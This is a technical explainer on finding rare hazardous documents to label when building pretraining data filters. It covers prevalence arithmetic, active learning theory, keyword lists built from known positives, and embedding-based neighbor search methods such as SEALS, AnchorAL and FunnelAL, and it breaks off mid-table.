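# Active learning and targeted sampling to find rare hazardous documents for labeling

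## Why random sampling fails when hazardous documents are rare

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted documents from the text used to train a language model. Most of that text comes from a crawl, a very large collection of web pages. A few of the pages are hazardous documents, meaning they contain knowledge useful to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some developers have tried to remove these before training so that the model never learns from them. They usually use a classifier, a program that gives each document a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for documents that look more hazardous. The developer then drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

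A classifier learns from documents that people have already labeled hazardous or harmless. Nearly every page in a crawl is harmless, so a person labeling pages at random could work for days without finding a hazardous one (a positive). Targeted sampling draws pages from parts of the crawl where positives are more likely, such as pages that contain certain words. Active learning uses the scores of a partly trained classifier to choose which pages to label next. Both save a great deal of labeling, but they train the classifier on examples that don't represent the crawl as a whole.

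### Why the filter is a small classifier

A large language model prompted with a written definition of hazardous content can act as a judge, labeling documents in place of a human expert. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the methods tested. Anthropic did not use it to label the full corpus because that was too expensive, and instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model that had scored almost as well.

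In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered a crawl of 409,935,485 documents and trained models from scratch on what was left. They estimate that passing text once through a model takes about two operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training their model of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens took about 3.14 × 10²² operations. By the same formula, one pass of a 70-billion-parameter judge model over the 500 billion tokens of their crawl would take 7 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as the training run. The pass would be a smaller fraction of a larger training run, but here even a judge the same size as the model being trained would add roughly a quarter to the compute.

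O'Brien and colleagues instead used a two-stage filter that took 0.83% of training compute. They first checked each document against a blocklist, a list of terms that mark a document for closer review, and then ran a small classifier only on documents that contained at least two of the terms. According to a companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the main filtering run used no large language model.

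A language-model judge is still useful for labeling a sample. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label 128,000 documents and trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on the labels. Other teams combine judges with people. The filter in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) takes the higher of two scores, one from a classifier trained on 10,000 expert-annotated examples and one from a language-model judge. Experts are slow and expensive, while a judge is fast but makes mistakes that nobody checks one by one. The developer pays for each label in either case, so it matters a lot which documents are labeled.

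### The labeling loop

Active learning spends the labeling budget in rounds. The version that Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, set out is the standard one:

1. The developer assembles a seed set, the first labeled documents. It has to contain some positives.
2. The developer trains a first classifier on the seed set.
3. The classifier scores the pool, meaning the documents that nobody has labeled yet, and a query strategy picks the next batch. The query strategy is simply a rule. Uncertainty sampling, the best-known one, picks the documents on which the classifier is least sure, which for a yes-or-no question are those with scores closest to 0.5.
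4. Experts or a judge label the batch.
5. The developer adds the batch to the labeled set, trains the classifier again, and goes back to step 3 until the money runs out.

With a budget of *B* labels and batches of *b* documents, the loop runs for *B*/*b* rounds. Silcock and Löwe use batches of 100 and a seed set of 100 documents, half of them positive. Random sampling fits the same loop as a query strategy that ignores the scores.

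In its plain form, step 3 takes a lot of computation because the classifier has to score the entire pool again in every round. In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), who built small classifiers at the US Federal Reserve Board from a judge's labels, count this exhaustive search as one of the two main weaknesses of ordinary uncertainty sampling. But rarity causes a problem earlier, in step 1. If the first classifier has seen no positives, its scores are meaningless, and every later choice depends on them.

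### One crawl in numbers

Prevalence is the share of documents in a collection that are positives. Silcock and Löwe call random sampling prohibitively expensive at a prevalence of around 1%, where labeling 1,000 random documents yields about ten positives. Weapons-relevant text is plausibly much rarer.

In a hypothetical crawl of 100 million documents, 100,000 are hazardous, a prevalence of 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain one hazardous document on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The average number of labels needed is the number of hazardous documents wanted divided by the prevalence, so a developer who wants 5,000 of them would have to label about 5,000 / 0.001 = 5 million documents. At two minutes per document, this would take one expert working 2,000 hours a year about 83 years.

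Suppose that a keyword search returns 5 million of the documents and that 80,000 of these are hazardous. These 5 million documents form a stratum, a part of the crawl that the developer samples at a separate rate, with a prevalence of 1.6%. Labeling random documents from this stratum yields 5,000 positives after 312,500 labels, a sixteenth as many labels as random sampling from the whole crawl requires. The work would take the same expert a little over five years, or a team of ten about six months.

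The other 20,000 positives are among the 95 million documents that the search did not return. About 0.02% of those documents are positive, or one in 4,750, so finding just 1,000 positives by random labeling would take 4.75 million labels. The search makes most positives easier to find, but finding one of the rest by random labeling takes nearly five times as many labels as finding a positive in the whole crawl.

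*A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Wankmüller, 2022) defines two measures of how well a filter or search works, using three counts. True positives (TP) are hazardous documents that the filter flags, false positives (FP) are harmless documents that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are hazardous documents that it misses.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

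Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter flags. If the developer deleted everything the keyword search returned, recall would be 80% and precision 1.6%. Accuracy, the share of documents sorted correctly, is useless here because a filter that flags nothing is right about 99.9% of the invented crawl but catches no hazardous documents. The keyword search catches 80% of them but is right about only 95% of the crawl.

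A lower threshold increases recall by catching more positives, but it usually reduces precision because it also catches more harmless text. Wankmüller, who writes for social scientists collecting articles on a topic, ranks recall slightly higher than precision, because a researcher can remove irrelevant documents afterwards but never sees the relevant ones that the search missed. Recall also matters more for a weapons filter, because missed documents go into the training data, though false positives do some harm too. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier set for very high recall could still suppress medical ability in a large enough model, but the more aggressive filters also made their models somewhat worse at everything else.

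The two measures are often combined in the F1 score, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever either measure is low.

Needing 5 million labels is a bigger problem for human experts than for an automated judge, which could label that many pages of the hypothetical crawl. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used such a judge to label 3 million web pages for several broad kinds of harm. It then built a training set of 258,000 documents, leaving out most of the pages the judge had found safe, so over 90% of the labeled pages were never used to train the classifier.

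A cheaper judge lowers the cost of labeling a large random sample, but it could not easily label the documents accurately enough when hazardous ones are so rare. Suppose it recognizes every hazardous document and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. In 5 million random documents, it would find the 5,000 hazardous ones but also flag nearly 50,000 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its "hazardous" labels would be wrong. In 312,500 documents from the keyword stratum, it would also find 5,000 hazardous documents, with only about 3,000 false positives. The stratum's advantage is a little smaller than these figures suggest, because its harmless documents share vocabulary with the hazardous ones and the judge will probably err on them more often.

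### The definition decides how rare the documents are

The 0.1% rate assumed so far depends on how the developer defines "hazardous." In beekeeping, to use a harmless example, a definition that covers every page about bees would include garden blogs and honey recipes, so positives would be easy to find. A definition that covers only working instructions for one unusual way of rearing queens might match a few hundred pages in the whole crawl.

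O'Brien and colleagues give a measured case. Their target was proxy documents, texts on dual-use biology that are not dangerous in themselves and stand in for texts that are. Removing every document with two or more blocklist terms took out 8.42% of the crawl, about 34.5 million documents. Removing only those that the classifier also scored above 0.5 took out 0.94%, or about 3.9 million. These are shares removed and include mistakes, so neither is a true prevalence. But they show how far the size of the target moves with the rule that draws its edge. Carried over to a crawl of 100 million documents, such rates change the labeling bill enormously:

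| Share of the crawl that counts as a positive | Positives in 100 million documents | Random labels needed for 5,000 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 8.42% (blocklist alone, O'Brien and colleagues) | 8,420,000 | about 59,000 |
| 0.94% (blocklist, then classifier at 0.5) | 940,000 | about 532,000 |
| 0.1% (the invented crawl) | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.01% (a narrower definition) | 10,000 | 50,000,000 |

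In the top row random sampling works perfectly well. In the bottom row it means labeling half the crawl.

A developer could therefore avoid the sampling problem by defining hazard broadly, but the filter would then remove useful science. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far a filter can target harmful information when the same scientific knowledge serves benign users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* suggests that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. If so, any filter will either miss some hazardous material or remove some useful material. A developer who still wants a narrow filter has to search for examples, because random sampling will find too few.

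### What targeted selection distorts

Searching for positives instead of drawing them at random causes three kinds of trouble: missing kinds of document, shifted scores and flattering tests.

A seed set built by keyword search can miss whole kinds of positive document, because the search returns only positives that contain the keywords. Silcock and Löwe give the example of news coverage of contraception, where articles that use the seemingly precise term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. A classifier trained on such a seed set may give confidently low scores to every other kind of positive document. Uncertainty sampling then skips those documents because their scores are far from 0.5, and the next classifier has the same gap. Silcock and Löwe point out that the gap is hard to fix, because a developer who knew which kinds were missing could have searched for them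 in the first place.

Training on a sample enriched with positives inflates the classifier's scores. Suppose half the training documents are hazardous, and nine out of ten training documents that score 0.9 are positives. In the hypothetical crawl, where harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, fewer than one in a hundred documents with that score would be hazardous. The scores may still rank documents well, but they can no longer be read as probabilities, and a threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning. About a third of O'Brien and colleagues' training documents were positives, and they settled on a threshold of 0.0105 for their standard classifier.

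Tests that resemble the training data overstate a classifier's performance. On a test set that is half hazardous, a classifier that catches 90% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.94. On the invented crawl, the same classifier would flag 90,000 hazardous documents and 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be 8% and its F1 score 0.15.

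The precision of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist fell in a similar way. It was 58% on a test set drawn from curated collections, mostly scientific papers. It fell to 44% when they added web pages that a judge had labeled, though more than a third of the documents in that second test set were still positives. On the crawl itself, only about 11% of the documents that the blocklist caught were positives, if the classifier's labels at a threshold of 0.5 are taken as correct.

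Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they tested their classifiers on synthetic ones written by a language model. Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. But when they added Claude as a second step after the small model in the actual filter, the model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons-relevant knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real pages differ from the synthetic documents used in the test.

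## What theory says about finding a rare class

One advantage of random labeling is that a developer can work out in advance how likely it is to turn up a given kind of document. Let *q* be the prevalence of one subgroup of the hazardous documents, such as lecture notes as opposed to journal papers, as a share of the whole crawl. One random label misses the subgroup with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* random labels all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. This gives

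chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

When *q* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*nq*), so only the product *nq* matters. In the invented crawl, 0.1% of documents are hazardous. If 1% of those are lecture notes, *q* is 1 in 100,000. A developer who labels 100,000 random documents will find one set of hazardous lecture notes on average, but has only about a 63% chance of finding any.

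| Prevalence of the subgroup | Labels for a 50% chance of one hit | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The 95% column is always about 3/*q*. By the same rule, a developer who labels *n* random documents and finds no lecture notes can be 95% confident that their prevalence is below 3/*n*. After 100,000 labels, a crawl of 100 million documents could still contain as many as 3,000 of them.

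The formula assumes that the labeler recognizes every positive. If an expert recognizes only half of the lecture notes, this effectively halves *q*, and the 63% falls to 39%. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) gives the first theoretical analysis of how many labels active learning needs when the expert recognizes only some positives. Its bounds still depend on how common positives are.

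### Why a clever strategy cannot speed up the first find

Active learning can save many labels when both classes are common. Suppose documents lie along a line and everything to the right of some unknown point is positive. The learner (the classifier together with its query strategy) gets a label for the middle document, discards the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeats. In Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning* (2011), this takes about 20 labels where random sampling would need a million.

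The saving in labels disappears when the positives are a small region in an unknown place. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), Dasgupta spread the data around the edge of a circle and used straight lines as classifiers. A line near the edge cuts off a short arc, which here represents the hazardous documents. Everything else on the circle is harmless. If the circle is divided into 100,000 arcs with equal shares of the data, and exactly one arc is hazardous, the learner starts with 100,000 candidate lines, each cutting off a different arc. Each "harmless" label rules out only one of them.

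To have a 50% chance of finding the arc, even the best strategy must therefore check about half of the possible arcs, or 50,000. Random labeling needs about 69,000 labels for the same chance, and the only reason for the difference is that it sometimes checks the same arc more than once.

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) gives the same argument in a more general form. The argument compares any learner with an imaginary copy that gets the default answer, here "harmless," to every question. Both ask the same questions until the real learner finds its first positive. Until then, the learner finds out only where the positives are not, so it could have fixed its list of questions in advance.

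Dasgupta's general result applies when *N* candidate classifiers each differ from a common default on a separate region, and every region has a weight above the permitted error ε. For some of these candidates, the learner needs at least *N* labels, however much unlabeled data the crawl collects.

Finding the first positive takes 100,000 random labels on average. After that, the learner only has to find the two ends of the arc by binary search. In a pool of a million documents, this takes about 40 labels, 20 for each end.

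Labeling more common documents can sometimes help find the rare ones. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a few of the points lie on a second circle, which the true boundary divides in half. The learner needs only a few labels to locate the boundary there, and can then use it to work out where to look on the first circle. In text, the second circle would be a common, harmless topic that divides along the same line as the hazardous one, such as between technical and popular writing. The theory doesn't guarantee that such a topic exists.

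Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, object that bounds of this kind count the labels needed to prove that a classifier is good as well as those needed to find it. If the crawl contained no positives, a learner that called everything harmless would be right from the start, but it would need about 1/ε labels to verify this, where ε is the permitted error. When the positives fill an interval of weight *w* on a line, they show that a learner can find the first positive with about 1/*w* labels and then reach error ε with a number proportional to log(1/ε). They treat 1/*w* as a constant because *w* stays fixed as ε shrinks.

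This is a fair point about active learning in general, but it doesn't help much here. For a rare class, 1/*w* is more labels than the developer can collect. A developer who has found no lecture notes also needs to know whether any exist, so the developer can't skip the labels used for proof.

With more than one dimension, even the first positive may not help much. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied flat boundaries in *d* dimensions with Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. If the rare class has prevalence *p*, a learner needs roughly *d*/*p* labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, unless its pool is exponentially large in *d*. In many dimensions, two random points almost always lie nearly at right angles, so finding one positive barely helps to find the next. The learner needs about 1/*p* more labels for each of the second and third positives, and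 the average of the positives points towards the rare region only after it has found about *d* of them. With 100 dimensions and a prevalence of 0.1%, this comes to about 100,000 labels.

The number of labels needed falls to about 1/*p* plus a term proportional to *d* if the learner can construct its own points and ask for their labels. If the learner is also given a few random positives, the 1/*p* term disappears. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that these positives might come from existing datasets.

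### What search adds

A person who wants examples of hate speech searches for them rather than labeling random web pages. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) adds this to the theory by giving the learner two kinds of query. With LABEL, the ordinary kind, the learner picks a document and gets its label. With SEARCH, the learner submits its version space, the set of all classifiers that still fit the labels collected so far. It gets back a labeled document that every one of those classifiers gets wrong, or nothing if there is no such document.

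The counterexample has to be a document that every classifier in the version space gets wrong, because a mistake by a single classifier may be uninformative. If the current classifier has placed the edge of an interval slightly too far to the left, a document at that edge corrects the edge but gives the learner no information about the rest of the crawl. If every classifier in the version space gets a document wrong, the classifiers the learner is considering are all too simple.

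Keyword seeding is a special case of searching for a counterexample. The learner starts with only one classifier, which labels every document harmless, so any hazardous document is a counterexample. When the hazardous class is a single interval on a line, one such example reduces the number of labels needed to reach error ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

The more interesting case is a hazardous class in several pieces. Suppose the positives fill *k* separate intervals, one for each subgroup. The algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues starts with the simplest family of classifiers and alternates between the two kinds of help:

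1. It calls SEARCH on the current version space.
2. If SEARCH returns a counterexample, such as a positive from an interval that the learner has not yet found, the algorithm moves to a more complex family that can fit it.
3. If SEARCH returns nothing, the algorithm halves the error it will tolerate, or stops if the error is already small enough.
4. It uses LABEL on documents about which the surviving classifiers disagree, then returns to step 1.

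This takes at most *k* + log₂(1/ε) searches. With five subgroups and a permitted error of one in a million, the limit is 25 searches. The number of labels grows with powers of *k* and of log(1/ε), but no longer with 1/ε.

These results assume that search never fails. SEARCH returns nothing only when there is nothing to find, but a person's search can also return nothing because they used the wrong words. Finding a subgroup that no query reaches still takes about 1/*q* random labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues also assume that the label on a found document matches the best available classifier. They argue that searchers pick clear-cut examples, which seems reasonable, but it also means that searches will tend to find the obvious documents first.

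### How a learner misses a whole cluster

A learner that already has some positives can still fail, and more labels will not necessarily rescue it. Dasgupta's survey gives a small example in one dimension, which is easiest to follow with 1,000 documents in order along a line:

- 450 harmless documents at the far left
- 50 positives a little further along
- 50 documents in the middle, of which the left half are harmless and the right half positive
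- 450 positives at the far right

The classifier is a single cut-off that labels documents to its left "harmless" and those to its right "positive". The developer starts by labeling ten random documents. There is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten come from the two large groups. If they do, and both groups appear, the first cut-off lands near the middle of the line. Uncertainty sampling then picks the document closest to the cut-off, which is in the middle group. Each new label moves the cut-off only slightly, so every later pick also comes from the middle group.

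The cut-off settles at the center of the middle group, where it misclassifies the 50 positives in the second group, a 5% error. A cut-off just to the left of those 50 would misclassify only the 25 harmless documents in the middle group, a 2.5% error. The learner never reaches this better cut-off, even with unlimited labels, because the 50 positives lie well inside the region it confidently classifies as harmless.

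The problem is harder to notice when the class is rare. If the learner misses all the lecture notes in the invented crawl, its error rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points and its overall recall falls by one point, even though its recall on lecture notes is zero.

Dasgupta describes two ways to avoid the trap. One is to keep the whole version space and label any document about which the surviving classifiers disagree. After the ten seed labels, cut-offs anywhere between the two large groups are still possible, so the learner requests labels from the second group. But if the positives may be a small interval anywhere on the line and the learner has found none of them, the surviving classifiers disagree about almost every document. The learner then needs about as many labels to find the positives as it would by sampling at random.

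The other way is to sample by cluster. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, first group the unlabeled documents into a tree of clusters, from one large cluster at the top down to single documents. The learner chooses a cluster and always draws a document from it at random. It splits clusters with mixed labels into smaller ones and requests more labels there than in clusters that look pure. In the example, random draws soon show that the left half of the line is mixed, and the learner splits it until the 50 positives are separated from the negatives.

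This works with any family of classifiers, and it needs few labels if the documents fall into a small number of nearly pure clusters. Rare classes are still hard to find, though. By the 3/*n* rule, if 30 documents sampled from a cluster are all labeled harmless, up to 10% of the cluster could still be hazardous, so a small hazardous group inside a large harmless cluster can easily be missed.

### How far the results carry over to pretrained models

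The detection formula requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it applies to a fine-tuned language model as well as a linear classifier. The other results require more assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that the labels are clean. Dasgupta's 2005 bounds, the interval calculations and the basic search algorithm all assume that some classifier in the family agrees with every label. When the best classifier still has an error rate of ν, Dasgupta's survey gives a lower bound of about *d*ν²/ε² labels for some datasets, where *d* now measures the flexibility of the classifier family and ε is the excess error allowed. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, with no pattern that a classifier could learn, ν is about 1%. A useful filter for the invented crawl needs an excess error well below the 0.1% prevalence, say 0.01%. The bound is then about 10,000 labels for each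 unit of *d*. Random sampling would need about a million per unit, so active learning can still reduce labeling a hundredfold, but it loses the much larger savings of binary search.

The results also assume a fixed family of classifiers with limited flexibility. Neural networks form a vast family, and nobody can list the ones that fit the labels so far. *GALAXY* (Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2022) instead analyzes a network that classifies every labeled document correctly. The true boundary lies somewhere between the labeled harmless documents and the labeled positives in the network's ranking, but it may be far from a score of 0.5. If so, uncertainty sampling can pick a batch with no positives. The *GALAXY* method labels a document in the middle of the stretch between the two labeled groups, then keeps halving that stretch until it reaches the boundary. This helps with a misplaced threshold,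 but it would not find a cluster that the network ranks far down among the harmless documents.

Pretraining could also make the problem easier than the theory suggests. The *d*/*p* bound relies on points with no structure, whereas a pretrained model places texts of similar meaning close together, so finding one positive may lead to others. The model may also already separate a missing group from the harmless documents, though a fine-tuned classifier could still confidently misclassify that group. When Silcock and Löwe tested this, almost every query strategy recovered the missing group in news articles, but on hate speech the uncertainty-based strategies recovered less of it than random sampling did.

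## Experiments on finding the first examples with keywords and embeddings

At two minutes per label, a person labeling random documents from the invented crawl needs about 33 hours on average to find a hazardous one. Using a search engine is better if it takes less time. If half the crawl were hazardous, random labeling would find one every four minutes on average, so there would be little reason to search.

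Attenberg and Provost, in *Why label when you can search?* (2010), proposed letting people search for examples when one class is extremely rare, instead of only labeling the ones a classifier picks. Lesci and Vlachos, in *AnchorAL* (2024), say that searching takes people longer than labeling, may work less well once the first examples have been found, and depends on people thinking of useful keywords.

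People are bad at thinking of keywords. According to Wankmüller, *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) found that one person's list contains only a small part of the words that could refer to a subject, and that two people's lists barely overlap. One likely reason is that recalling some words makes related words harder to recall. Recognizing a relevant document is easier, so it makes sense to take the keywords from documents that experts already know to be positives. This used to be unusual, and only one of the 17 social science studies that Wankmüller lists as using keywords chose them by how often they occurred in relevant texts.

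### Building a keyword list from known positives

Suppose a developer wants to find web pages about rearing queen bees. The developer already has 200 such pages and 200 other pages about beekeeping for comparison.

1. A program extracts every word and two-word phrase from the 200 queen-rearing pages. These are the candidate terms.
2. The program scores each term by how much more often it occurs in the queen-rearing pages than in the other beekeeping pages. If *a* queen-rearing pages and *b* comparison pages contain the term, a simple score is (*a* + 1) / (*b* + 1).
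3. An expert looks through the highest-scoring terms and removes the accidental ones. The developer then expands the list with synonyms, other spellings and translations.
4. The developer searches the crawl for the terms, draws a sample of the matching pages, and labels it.

| Term (invented counts) | Queen-rearing pages | Other beekeeping pages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell cup | 80 | 1 | 40.5 |
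| grafting | 120 | 4 | 24.2 |
| Doolittle method | 3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| queen | 196 | 98 | 2.0 |
| honey | 150 | 180 | 0.8 |

Without the added ones, "Doolittle method" would get an infinite score on the strength of three pages.

The comparison pages have to be about a similar subject. If the developer had compared the queen-rearing pages with random web pages, "honey" would have scored very high, and the search would have returned every honey recipe in the crawl. But comparing with other beekeeping pages doesn't show what a term means elsewhere. "Grafting" is also used in gardening and surgery, so the developer should check how many pages it matches in a random sample of the crawl, and perhaps require it to occur together with "larva". O'Brien and colleagues require a document to contain two of the 6,178 terms on their biology blocklist, which has a similar effect.

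A random sample of all the keyword matches can miss the rarer terms. If "queen" matches 2 million pages and "cell cup" matches 1,000, a random sample of 500 matches will probably contain no page with "cell cup". Drawing 50 pages for each term avoids this. The developer should record how many pages each term matched and how many were drawn, because any later correction for the uneven sampling depends on these numbers.

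### How well keyword lists work

Wankmüller tested keyword lists on three labeled collections: German tweets about refugees, social media posts that insult disabled people, and Reuters news articles about crude oil. She fitted a logistic regression to each whole collection, which gives every word a weight for how strongly it predicts relevance. From the 50 words with the highest weights, she drew 100 lists of ten, favoring those with higher weights. For each list, she counted a document as relevant if it contained any of the ten words.

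| Collection | Documents | Share relevant | F1 of worst list | F1 of best list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 24,420 | 3.0% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Posts | 44,671 | 2.2% | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| News articles | 10,377 | 5.5% | 0.26 | 0.65 |

These results are mediocre, even though the keywords were chosen using labels for the whole collection, an advantage that no developer who needs a seed set has. The gap between the best and worst lists is also large, considering that every list came from the same 50 words.

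Wankmüller then expanded the lists automatically. She used word embeddings, in which each word is a list of numbers, and measured how close two words are by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each keyword, she added between one and nine of the closest words. This increased recall but usually lowered precision by more, so F1 tended to fall. The keyword lists for news already found nearly all the relevant articles, so longer lists could add almost only irrelevant ones. F1 rose slightly on the tweets and posts, but only with embeddings trained on large outside collections.

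Part of the problem was words with several meanings. "Vegetables" was a strong keyword for the insulting posts, but the words closest to it in general web text included "veggies", "fruits" and "potatoes". Embeddings trained on the posts themselves were no better, probably because the collection was too small. They placed "vegetables" near "100,000" and "name". A hazardous topic whose technical terms have everyday meanings would have the same problem.

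She also tried topic models, which group words that tend to occur together and let the researcher pick out the relevant groups. These did well on crude oil, with a best F1 of 0.69, because one topic was clearly about oil. On the posts, no topic matched the subject, and the best of 1.7 million settings reached an F1 of only 0.18.

Active learning with 1,000 labels beat the average keyword list by 0.19 to 0.48 in F1. But its seed set was 250 random documents, which would have contained about 5 to 14 positives in these collections. In the invented crawl, 250 random documents would contain 0.25 positives on average, so active learning would usually have no positives to start from.

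F1 is also the wrong measure for a seed search, because it penalizes false positives that a labeler will remove anyway. A list whose matches are 5% hazardous is useless as a filter, but in the invented crawl, labeling those matches finds positives 50 times faster than labeling at random. An expanded list with a lower F1 can therefore be the better choice if the added words bring in new kinds of document.

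### Retrieving the neighbors of known examples

An embedding search needs no keywords, only a few known positives. It works like this:

1. A pretrained model turns every document in the pool into an embedding. This is the expensive step, but the developer does it only once.
2. The developer stores the embeddings in an index, which finds the closest ones to a query without comparing the query with all of them. Some indexes link each embedding to others nearby, and a search moves along the links towards the query. It may miss a few of the true neighbors.
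3. For each known positive, the index returns the *k* nearest documents.
4. Experts or a judge label some or all of these.
5. Each new positive becomes another query, and the search repeats.

The same index can reduce the compute needed for later rounds of active learning, because the classifier no longer has to score the whole pool each time. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou et al., 2020) proposed SEALS, which scores only the neighbors of labeled documents. Whenever someone labels a document as positive or negative, SEALS adds its *k* nearest neighbors to the candidates. With *k* = 100 and 2,000 labels, there are at most 200,000 candidates, however large the pool.

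Coleman and colleagues' main tests used images. They started with five positives and 95 random negatives for each category and collected up to 2,000 labels, choosing the candidates with the highest scores. In a pool of 639,906 images where each category made up 0.11% to 0.20%, SEALS found 74.2% of the positives while scoring only 6% of the pool. Scoring the entire pool found 74.5%. In a pool of 6.8 million images with categories as rare as 0.002%, both approaches found about 35% of the positives, and SEALS scored 0.8% of the images. SEALS took 82 seconds of computing time, nearly all of it spent looking up neighbors, compared with 285 seconds for scoring the entire pool.

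The largest test used 10 billion images. SEALS finished each round in seconds on one 24-core machine, whereas scoring every image took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores. Selecting the images with the most uncertain classifications worked almost as well with SEALS as with the full pool. Labeling the highest-scoring images trained the classifier poorly, probably because many were near-duplicates. Web crawls contain a lot of copied text, so removing duplicates before searching should help.

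Restricting the candidates also means that the learner can only move outwards from its seeds. Coleman and colleagues analyze an ideal case in which a flat boundary separates the positives perfectly. Leaving out a constant for how varied the seeds are, the number of labels needed is on the order of

*d* × (γ/δ + log(*d*δ/ε))

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, γ is an upper limit on how far a seed lies from the boundary, δ is the radius within which documents count as neighbors, and ε is the permitted error in the boundary's position. The γ/δ term accounts for moving from the seeds to the boundary in steps of length δ. After that, the learner narrows down the boundary's position about as fast as if it could search the whole pool. The proof requires at least *d* − 1 labeled seeds, but the smallest test used only 100 seed images with 256-dimensional embeddings, so the theory does not explain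 why the method worked there.

Lesci and Vlachos tested neighbor search on text with a method called AnchorAL. Each round, AnchorAL chooses up to ten labeled documents from each class, called anchors, that are spread widely across the embedding space. It retrieves the 50 unlabeled documents nearest to each anchor, or at most 1,000 for two classes, and the query strategy chooses from these. Because each round uses different anchors, the candidate set stays small, while in SEALS it grows with every label.

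In one test, the rare class was the "agriculture" category of an Amazon dataset, which made up 0.09% of the pool, close to the 0.1% in the invented crawl. Each run fine-tuned a BERT classifier with 110 million parameters, used uncertainty sampling to choose documents, and stopped after six hours. Scoring the whole pool every round was so slow that the run reached only 475 labels. AnchorAL reached 3,700 labels and spent 4.4 minutes choosing documents, compared with 85 minutes for SEALS.

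Much of AnchorAL's advantage in accuracy came from this speed. When Lesci and Vlachos compared AnchorAL and SEALS after the same number of labels, the classifiers were about equally good at finding the rare class, and SEALS was slightly ahead on two of the four tasks. When they replaced AnchorAL's neighbor search with 1,000 random documents, its score for the rare class fell by more than half. A random set of this size contains about one agriculture document on average.

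### Starting from a single example

SEALS and AnchorAL both started with at least five positives. *FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the labeler starts with one positive and one negative. The method narrows the pool in two stages, as a video site does to pick a few recommendations from millions of videos.

The first stage retrieves up to 512 neighbors of each known positive. It then gives each retrieved image *j* a score:

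*s*(*j*) = (share of known positives that retrieved *j*) × (1 / (1 + *D*))²

*D* is the average distance between *j* and the positives that retrieved it. If six of ten positives retrieve an image at an average distance of 0.2, it scores 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42. If only two retrieve it, at an average distance of 0.05, it scores 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.18. FunnelAL keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring images.

This way of scoring could work against unusual positives. If only one of 50 positives retrieves an image, that image can score at most 0.02, so the neighbors of the only known example of some subgroup may not be selected.

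In the second stage, a small neural network ranks the candidates. FunnelAL trains it from scratch each round on pairs of one positive and one negative, so that it learns to score the positive higher. The labeler gets the top 20, and the batches grow by a fifth whenever every image in a batch is positive. When the share of positives over three batches falls below 70%, FunnelAL takes 60% of each batch from the top of the ranking and the other 40% from images for which the averaged prediction of two simple classifiers is least certain.

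Rostami and Goodwin used five image datasets. Three were small benchmarks of birds, aircraft and aerial photographs, with 2,100 to about 11,800 images each. The fourth had satellite pictures of 83,412 sites. The fifth was iNaturalist, with 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They searched it for 20 species that each made up about 0.01% of the photographs. They held back a fifth of every dataset for testing and ran each search five times with different starting images.

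On the benchmarks, FunnelAL found positives faster and trained better classifiers than uncertainty sampling, AnchorAL and the version of SEALS that picks uncertain images. It did about as well as the version of SEALS that picks the highest-scoring images, except on aircraft, where it was clearly better. The results were more mixed on iNaturalist, where the comparison included PF-MA, which scores the whole pool and labels the least certain of its predicted positives first.

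| Method on iNaturalist, after 600 labels | Positives found | F1 on test images | Computing time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunnelAL | 82% | 0.58 | 105 s |
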